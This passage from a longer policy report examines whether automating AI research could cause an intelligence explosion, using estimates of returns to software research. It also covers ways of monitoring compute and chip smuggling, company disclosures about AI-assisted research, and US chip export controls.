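2. The company uses it to run more copies of its AI on the same chips, or to train a more capable AI with the same compute.
3. The larger or more capable AI workforce looks for the next improvement.

AI systems could supply a very large research workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is a researcher's daily output, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI systems would take no more computing power to run than today's.

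More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because they find the easiest improvements first and the rest take more work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, weigh added research effort against this growing difficulty using the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles research labour. When r is above 1, each doubling of effort therefore more than doubles research labour, and progress accelerates. Progress continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

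Chan and colleagues use an equation that can be written as

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

where A is software efficiency and E is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, β measures how quickly research gets harder, and r is λ divided by β.

Averaging estimates from three fields of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so their ratio, r, is about 1.4. When efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI systems doing research. The added researchers multiply the pace of progress by 2^1.40, or 2.64, but further improvements are harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^1.01, or 2.01. Progress is then 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last.

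With the same β and a λ of 0.81, r would be 0.8. Doubling the researchers would then multiply the pace by only 1.75, which isn't enough to make up for the greater difficulty, and the next doubling would take 15 percent longer. The table starts both cases with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the figure that Chan and colleagues use for recent gains in training efficiency:

| Doubling of efficiency | Months taken, r = 1.4 | Total months | Months taken, r = 0.8 | Total months |
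|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 15.6 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 12.6 | 6.8 | 22.5 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 30.3 |
| 6th | 1.2 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 39.4 |

In the accelerating case, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The timing depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That seems too high, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work, and GovAI's model caps λ at 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

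Estimates of r aren't precise enough to say which case applies. GovAI lists these, among others:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The vision and language estimates use the number of people who published papers in each field as a measure of research labour, which could make the estimates of r too high or too low. Most estimates also leave out post-training, so the true r may be higher. But they include gains that depended on larger training runs, and r would be lower without those.

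### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

The simple version of r treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, who published GovAI's model in October 2026, finds this assumption implausible. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

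GovAI's model therefore tracks capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, separately from efficiency, the research output from each unit of inference compute on those tasks.

Better efficiency isn't enough by itself, because the tasks that only people can do limit total research capacity. At the model's baseline settings, if AI could do half of all research tasks in unlimited quantities, research capacity would be only about 6 times what people could manage alone. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

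Better capability isn't enough either, because if AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

In this model, an explosion happens only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

| Input | Baseline | Range |
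|---|---|---|
| g_ν, yearly growth in efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold) | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| g_R, yearly growth in research staff | 0.86 (2.4-fold) | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| g_h, yearly growth in METR's time horizon | 1.93 (6.9-fold) | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| s, software's share of that growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| k, how quickly work thins out as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ, how easily some tasks can replace others | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

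The growth rates are in natural logarithms. At the baseline value of k, each time the horizon doubles, AI can take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

The efficiency returns are 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability returns are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The central estimates meet both conditions, though the efficiency estimate does so only narrowly.

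Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing inputs at random from distributions based on these ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. The 49 percent depends on the ranges, which he chose to cover the published evidence, and he doesn't treat it as the probability of an explosion. He considers the data too noisy, and too much about past AI development, to support a precise probability.

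He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns of the two in 80 percent of simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

The four estimates behind the baseline for efficiency growth differ greatly. The estimate from falling inference prices would give efficiency returns of 1.36 on its own, and the estimate that leaves out scale-dependent methods would give 0.10 on its own.

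The capability estimate also has a weak point, because k comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than an hour lowers k to 0.52 and the estimated returns to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

The model leaves out limits on training compute and experiment compute, either of which could prevent an explosion. Tadepalli does calculate that research inputs grow at 1.15 a year when experiment compute is included, which lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80. The model may also understate the chance of an explosion, because it assumes that people always keep some share of the work. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, that would count only as a gain in efficiency.

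### Correcting r for growing training runs

Growing training runs can inflate the measured gains from scale-dependent methods, and therefore r. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a method with a gain of 1.1 when researchers discover it and 4 after training runs have grown 1,000-fold. A company with a fixed stock of chips would get only the 1.1 gain.

Davidson argues that the size of this error depends on how companies measure progress. He compares two calculations for a company that trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a new one, using better methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026:

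- **The usual calculation:** Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing this by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a gain of about 3.3.
- **The calculation for fixed compute:** The company uses the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching that model with 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain is 2.5.

Davidson made up all these numbers. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, so their compute doesn't grow much between measurements. He concludes that scale-dependent methods make an explosion only slightly less likely.

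However, even a small correction can matter when r is close to 1. On a log scale, a gain of 2.5 is 24 percent smaller than a gain of 3.3. With research staff growing at GovAI's baseline rate, the correction would lower r from 1.40 to 1.07. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, and progress would slow instead of accelerating.

The correction could be much larger for estimates that cover many years of growing compute. The MIT team found that progress at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP was about half as fast as along the frontier, which would halve r. That probably overstates the correction, because a leading company that stopped adding chips could still test new methods in runs millions of times larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP.

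### Dividing research among millions of workers

In standard models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right for very large numbers of researchers. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test changes over several rounds.

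AI research has similar delays, because more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. A million AI researchers also need to avoid repeating one another's work and to combine their findings.

Trammell calls the tools for doing this parallelization technology. One example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. He distinguishes three cases:

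- If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual test based on r still applies.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI software itself, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

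AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But copies of one model tend to share biases, so a hundred of them may contribute much less than a hundred different researchers. Hardly anyone has studied how quickly coordination can improve. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time.

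A minimum time between AI generations would also keep growth from accelerating forever. In the path described in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), automation shortens that time until it reaches the minimum. Growth then continues at a fast but steady rate until it slows as software approaches its limits.

If each generation of models needs a three-month training run and doubles efficiency, growth can't exceed 16-fold a year. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, though a company might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training.

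An acceleration can also end because AI speeds up only part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half of a training run's compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process used no compute at all, the run's efficiency would only double. The paper predicts that AI will help most with problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as speeding up inference, and less with new model designs.

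### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources, that measured progress shows no runaway acceleration, and that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. He still expects very rapid progress, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

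Naam cites the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but that paper finds a much smaller gap. It measures capability on Epoch AI's index, where a gain of one point takes about 15 percent more training efficiency. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The paper estimates, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that the actual gain per point has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and is rising. By that estimate, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself.

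Both calculations describe research that people still partly do themselves, while the usual test based on r describes research done entirely by AI. The loop could therefore be too weak to cause an explosion today but strong enough later. Naam's case is more convincing as an argument that no explosion is under way than as an argument that full automation wouldn't cause one.

### How large a software explosion could be

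In 2025 Forethought simulated software progress at a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. With the stock of chips held constant, it estimated these chances:

| Amount of progress, at the recent pace | Chance of it happening within one year | Chance of it happening within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60 percent | 40 percent |
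| At least 10 years' worth | 20 percent | 10 percent |

The recent pace of progress includes gains from both hardware and software, which the simulation treats as equal. Matching three years of that progress with software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software gains.

Much of the result comes from an initial jump when the AI researchers start work. Forethought guessed that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Whether progress then accelerates depends on r. Forethought used a median of 1.2 for r and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Even if r is below 1, progress could be much faster than today's for a while before slowing down.

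Software also has a ceiling, since no method could fit an expert's abilities into a pocket calculator. To estimate it, Forethought assumed that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. If an AI that could fully automate AI research took 10²⁸ FLOP to train, matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. After allowing for uncertainty in these numbers, and for better data and learning algorithms than people have, Forethought put the ceiling at 6 to 16 further tenfold gains. In the simulation, r falls as software approaches this ceiling, so the acceleration eventually ends.

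These figures are mostly guesses, and Forethought recommends taking at most one significant figure seriously. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) reports that one of its researchers, James Tillman, doubts an estimate of the ceiling that relies on the Chinchilla scaling formula. That estimate involves an ideal honeybee-sized brain learning for a million years.

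The simulation also assumes that labour can replace experiment compute easily enough that speed has no upper limit (ρ = 0 in the substitution formula). It will overestimate the explosion if the need for experiments slows research more than this assumes, or if earlier AI systems have already found the easiest improvements.

### Better chips and more of them

**Chip design.** Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps with chip design. It can help to design chips that perform more operations per second or per dollar, and those chips can then run more AI systems to work on the next design. A new design adds no computing power until TSMC has manufactured the chips, which takes months, and some improvements need new factory equipment first. Diminishing returns apply here too, because progress in computer hardware has historically needed more and more research labour.

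AI systems could also control robots that build and run chip factories, data centres and power plants. The extra chips would run more AI systems, and the factories could make more robots.

If such an industry could build a complete copy of itself in two years, its output would grow 1.4-fold a year, much more slowly than AI chip sales grow now. But today's growth depends mostly on companies spending a larger share of the world's money on chips, which can't continue indefinitely. An industry that could copy itself would keep growing without a rising share of spending, and after 20 years it would be about 1,000 times as large.

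Companies can start a weaker version of this loop without robots, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that this already happens at individual companies. In principle, this weaker loop could accelerate AI progress even if software stopped improving, but better AI would have to raise economic output enough to pay for much more compute.

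The wider economy shows little sign of that so far. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

The loops can also strengthen one another. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13 percent of tasks is enough for explosive growth. The model assumes that tasks only people can do never delay the rest. If they did, growth would slow unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a similar result for software and hardware research combined.

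### Speed, delay and ceiling

| Loop | Starting speed | Delay in each round | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months | Up to several months if it needs a new training run, less for post-training or faster code | The best possible software on a fixed stock of chips |
| Chip design | Performance per dollar doubles about every 21 months | Months for manufacturing, longer if factories need new equipment | Physical limits on what a chip can do |
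| Chip production | Computing power sold doubles about every 9 months, mostly because of spending | Years for new factories, data centres and power plants | Energy, materials and land |

The software loop would probably accelerate first, because a company can use a better method on chips it already has. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* adds that an intelligence explosion on existing chips would be harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories.

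The hardware loops can take progress further because their gains multiply those from software. Even if software reaches its ceiling, a hundred times as many chips still provide a hundred times as much effective compute. More chips also allow more experiments, which could restart software progress that had slowed because there was too little compute to run them.

The stock of chips wouldn't stay fixed during a software explosion either, since manufacturers would still be filling earlier orders. Suppose total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. In the case above where r is 1.4, software doubles six times in 15 months, and new chips add 1.7 doublings of effective compute. Where r is 0.8, the same six doublings take 39 months and new chips add 4.3, so hardware contributes a larger share of the growth when the software loop is weaker.

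## Monitoring each route

If a company's software progress began to accelerate by itself, outsiders might learn of it only when the company released a much better model. New hardware is easier to detect, because someone has to sell the chips, ship them, install them in a building and supply the building with power, and each step leaves records that outsiders can check.

### From sales records to computing capacity

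Most estimates start with chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and news stories to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. If a chip maker earned $30 billion from AI chips in a quarter and charged an average of $30,000 each, it sold a million. If the average was instead $25,000, it sold 1.2 million, so any error in the price carries over into the count. Analysts then convert the count into H100-equivalents using each chip model's speed.

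The next step is to work out who owns the chips, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* does using company accounts, capital spending and studies of the largest data centres. This is easier because a few companies do most of the buying. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

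Working out who uses the chips is harder, because most leading developers rent them. OpenAI is the only one that has directly disclosed its capacity over several years, and it gave the figures as electrical power. Epoch AI converts these into H100-equivalents:

| End of year | Power | Estimated H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 | 1.9 kilowatts |
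| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 | 1.6 kilowatts |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1,743,000 | 1.1 kilowatts |

The last column falls because newer chips do more computation per watt. Applying the 2023 ratio to OpenAI's 2025 power would give about 980,000 H100-equivalents, just over half of Epoch AI's estimate.

The high end of Epoch AI's range is 2.5 times the low end for Google DeepMind, but only 1.3 times for SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind's range is wider because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses.

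Satellite images provide a separate check. Nearly all the power that chips draw turns into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power use. Analysts can count the cooling units in an image and estimate how much heat they remove, which indicates how much power the site draws. Building permits, generator permits and plans for grid connections give other estimates of a site's power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI needed 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a site that draws 400 megawatts would hold about 360,000 H100-equivalents.

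A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so outsiders can see new capacity coming long before it opens. But a finished building may stand partly empty while its owner waits for chips or power. Smaller sites and rented halls in shared buildings are also much easier to overlook.

### Where the chips end up

Stewart and his colleagues at Epoch AI report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. China's share includes chips made in China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists customs records and domestic production data as the sources.

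China's share is especially uncertain. A Federal Reserve (2026) note presents its figures for Chinese AI systems as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. Studies of individual sites add some detail. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

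Customs data can also suggest that chips have been smuggled. When one country exports something to another, both should record the trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Stewart notes that the prices in the data, $80,000 to $150,000 per server, are typical of AI servers.

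Smuggling would explain the gap, since smugglers have reason to hide their cargo from Malaysian officials but much less reason to hide it from Chinese ones. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, though, because customs offices can also differ in how they classify goods and record shipments that pass through several countries.

Other smuggled chips may not appear in any country's server statistics. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electric components and on their way from one Asian country to another, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

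Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with the chips named in indictments and news investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

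Epoch AI's results imply that smuggled chips made up between a fifth and more than half of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, but a million at 10 percent. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent.

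### Checking a chip's location

Visiting a buyer can reveal that chips are missing. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. But visits take time, and the owner can move the chips afterwards.

A location check built into the chip could run much more often. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways.

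A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip in Malaysia hasn't moved to Shenzhen by timing the chip's replies. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip's owner could delay a reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away.

The method has weaknesses. A slow connection can make an honest owner fail the check, so trusted servers have to be fairly close to the chips. Someone who copied a chip's secret key could answer from Malaysia while the chip ran in China. A chip with no internet connection can't answer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional location software for its customers, but smugglers presumably wouldn't install it.

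Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is, and its user could be in another country. Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of chip smuggling leaves out Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal at the time.

### What companies do with their chips

Outsiders know least about how the chips are being used. A satellite image looks the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company could move half its chips from serving customers to training without any change to its sales records, customs declarations or building permits.

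Companies, however, can closely track how their own chips are used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in the week after the company put security restrictions on its Astra model on 7 August, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The number working on other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis. The total number of chips in use hardly changed, so someone monitoring only OpenAI's electricity consumption would probably have missed the shift.

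### Outside signs of better software

Outsiders have to infer improvements in training methods from the models that companies release. They usually look for capability that compute doesn't explain, so their results depend on how accurately they estimate each model's training compute. If the estimate is three times too high, the model will seem a third as efficient as it is.

Analysts can track the price of a fixed level of performance without estimating training compute, and they can update it as soon as a model goes on sale. But the price also reflects cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins.

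Small open-weight models are easier to study because anyone can count their parameters and measure what they cost to run. On Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 136.8 in August 2025, close to GPT-4.5's February score of 137.6. The 90 percent range for the small model's score is 127 to 139. Such a match is evidence of catch-up progress, but it is little evidence of how fast the frontier is moving.

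All of these signs depend on a company releasing a model. If a company used a better method only in models for its own researchers, outsiders would have nothing to test.

### Signs from inside the companies

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing data on how much of their research AI does. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites figures from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration*. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for complex code used to run models. The OpenAI report put the overall rate in March at 23 percent.

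Use of coding agents has grown even faster. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. The November report puts the median at $2,400 a day, with the heaviest users reaching $23,000. In August, agents in the research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work.

These figures measure how much researchers use AI, which may not match how much faster they make discoveries. Agents can duplicate one another's work or produce code that nobody needs. OpenAI also ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its researchers had much more compute than before.

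The success rates are rough too. An AI classifier judges the outcomes, and according to a reply in a forum discussion of *Research acceleration*, the September report sampled 2 percent of conversations. A researcher had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat too high.

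A better indicator is a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results are comparable over time because the test stays the same. But it covers only one narrow kind of work, where someone else has set the goal and the results are easy to check.

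Researchers tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, so success rates from different months are hard to compare. A fixed list of tasks would help. Anthropic has catalogued 378 types of research task, and OpenAI sorts its agents' work using an Epoch AI scheme that runs from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. In OpenAI's data, high-level planning is still a minimal share of the text that agents write.

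METR's time horizons provide an independent measure comparable across companies. In November 2026, METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached as much as 27 hours. Testing has struggled to keep up with the models, and METR could earlier say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. A long horizon also means only that a model can do long tasks, and companies may still lack the compute or good ideas to turn that into faster research.

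### Why the capability index sped up

Epoch AI's capability index shows how hard it is to identify the cause of faster progress. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score among non-reasoning models rose about 6 points a year. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score has risen 14 points a year. The new trend line also started almost 5 points above the old one.

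Larger training runs alone can't explain the increase from 6 to 14 points a year. Suppose fivefold yearly growth in training compute produced the entire gain of 6 points a year before reasoning models. If points rise with the logarithm of compute, a gain of 14 points a year would take more than 40-fold yearly growth, far above any published estimate. GPT-5 also scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though it probably took less compute to train.

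New training methods fit the evidence better. DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after DeepSeek-V3 and built both from the same base model, but R1 scored 6.6 points higher. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its largest Qwen3 model, and the one that writes out its reasoning scored 5.7 points higher. Each gap equals about a year of progress at the old pace.

Such comparisons explain the initial jump, but the faster pace since then requires methods that kept improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that growth in METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index also accelerated, while growth in scores on WeirdML, a machine-learning test, did not. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of task, so we would expect this pattern if new training methods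 caused the acceleration. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change.

The new methods also use more compute that estimates of training compute tend to leave out. Over the same few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more inference compute. If this extra compute caused most of the acceleration, progress may slow as that compute becomes a larger share of the budget.

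AI-assisted research came too late to have started the acceleration. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, and the median OpenAI researcher was making only modest use of agents at the start of 2026. Record scores up to June 2026 fit a straight line reasonably well, with no obvious upturn as researchers adopted agents. But research may have been getting harder, in which case AI's help could have kept progress from slowing.

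In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about 6 points above Epoch AI's trend line and at the top of the trend's 90 percent range for a record model released then. Stewart and his colleagues mention the debate about AI speeding up research, but call the score just one data point.

The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, reports that the earlier analysis found speeds of about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after, based partly on highly uncertain scores from before 2023.

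Another approach, which the blogger nostalgebraist has taken, is to read the trend company by company. Epoch AI's scores from 2023 to August 2026 allow a simple version of this. The table gives the average yearly gain from each company's first listed model of each kind to its best:

| Company | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.8 points | 15.6 points |
| Anthropic | 11.5 points | 16.1 points |
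| Google | 12.2 points | 13.4 points |

Only OpenAI sped up as much as the overall index, and Google barely sped up at all. OpenAI had a large lead with GPT-4, and almost a year later the best score on the index was only 0.3 points higher. Anthropic and Google improved quickly during that time but were still catching up, so their progress didn't raise the best score.

Part of the acceleration in the index therefore reflects how long GPT-4 stayed in front. Each rate in the table depends on only two models, and GPT-4's score could plausibly be from 121 to 130, so the differences between companies are rough estimates. The index also has no natural unit, and a different scale could make the acceleration look larger or smaller. New training methods are still the best explanation for the initial jump, and probably for much of the faster progress since. Public data doesn't make clear how much of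 that progress came from the methods themselves and how much from the extra compute they use.

### What companies could disclose

Companies could answer much of this by testing Davidson's fixed-compute calculation on a real model. They would train it with their newest methods but only the previous year's training compute, then compare it with the previous year's model. If training compute grows fivefold a year, this test needs about a fifth as much compute as the new final run. Companies would have to count reinforcement learning as part of training compute and test both models with the same inference compute. They could publish the size of the gain without revealing how they achieved it.

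Companies could also report how much inference compute their models need for a fixed set of research tasks, which would be a far more direct measure of efficiency than inferring it from prices. In GovAI's model of automated research, knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, compared with only 24 percent for knowing all the other inputs.

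A third useful disclosure is how a company divides its compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments, customers and its own research agents. If most of the recent growth in compute went to reinforcement learning, added compute would be a more likely explanation for the faster rise in the capability index. The share used by research agents would indicate how much labour AI is contributing to the next generation of models.

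OpenAI argues that companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that can improve itself. GovAI notes that each developer currently reports different statistics, and that it isn't clear these are the most important ones. Companies would need to agree on common definitions, and an outside auditor would need access to internal records to check the results. Otherwise, a company could choose the tasks on which its progress looked fastest or slowest.

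### How the two routes compare

| What outsiders want to know | When they can find out | Size of the uncertainty | Need for company cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of a large new site | Often long before it opens | Depends on which chips go in | Low |
| Computing power used by one developer | Months later | High estimate is 1.3 to 2.7 times the low one | Moderate |
| Chips smuggled into China | Months or years later, if at all | High estimate is 5.5 times the low one | Low, but depends on investigators |
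| Yearly gain in training efficiency | After companies release models | Ho's high estimate is 25 times his low one | High |
| AI's contribution to research | When companies publish data | No agreed measure | Very high |

Hardware estimates can be badly wrong about secret transfers, but the main trends are visible because new capacity takes a long time to build. Software efficiency can improve much faster than companies report on it. In the accelerating example from the discussion of feedback loops, efficiency doubles three times in less than 11 months, so it could be eight times as high before a company published its next yearly report.

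## Rules on chips and large training runs

Hardware is easier for governments to regulate than software, for much the same reasons that it is easier for analysts to monitor. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and nearly all advanced ones depend on a handful of companies, including ASML for lithography machines, TSMC for manufacturing and three suppliers for memory. A government that controls what those companies sell doesn't need to know what a buyer plans to train. Training methods can spread through published papers or engineers who change jobs, and governments can't recall them once they have spread.

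Most hardware rules affect only new chips. This limits the rules less than it seems to, because chip sales grow so quickly that recent chips provide most of the world's computing power.

### Chipmaking equipment and chips

The current US controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The first version applied to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making chips for Chinese customers that exchanged data more slowly, such as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended the exemption for chips with slower connections.

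The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by how many bits each number has. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800.

The rules have since loosened for some chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the US would refuse to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Officials now decide case by case, and the volume shipped to China is limited to 50 percent of the volume sold in the United States. The Bureau has also suspended a rule that would extend its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for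 Affiliates* (2026) continues that suspension until 10 January 2027, so a blacklisted company can still buy some goods through a subsidiary that isn't on the list.

Congress may soon tighten the controls again. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
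- **The Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
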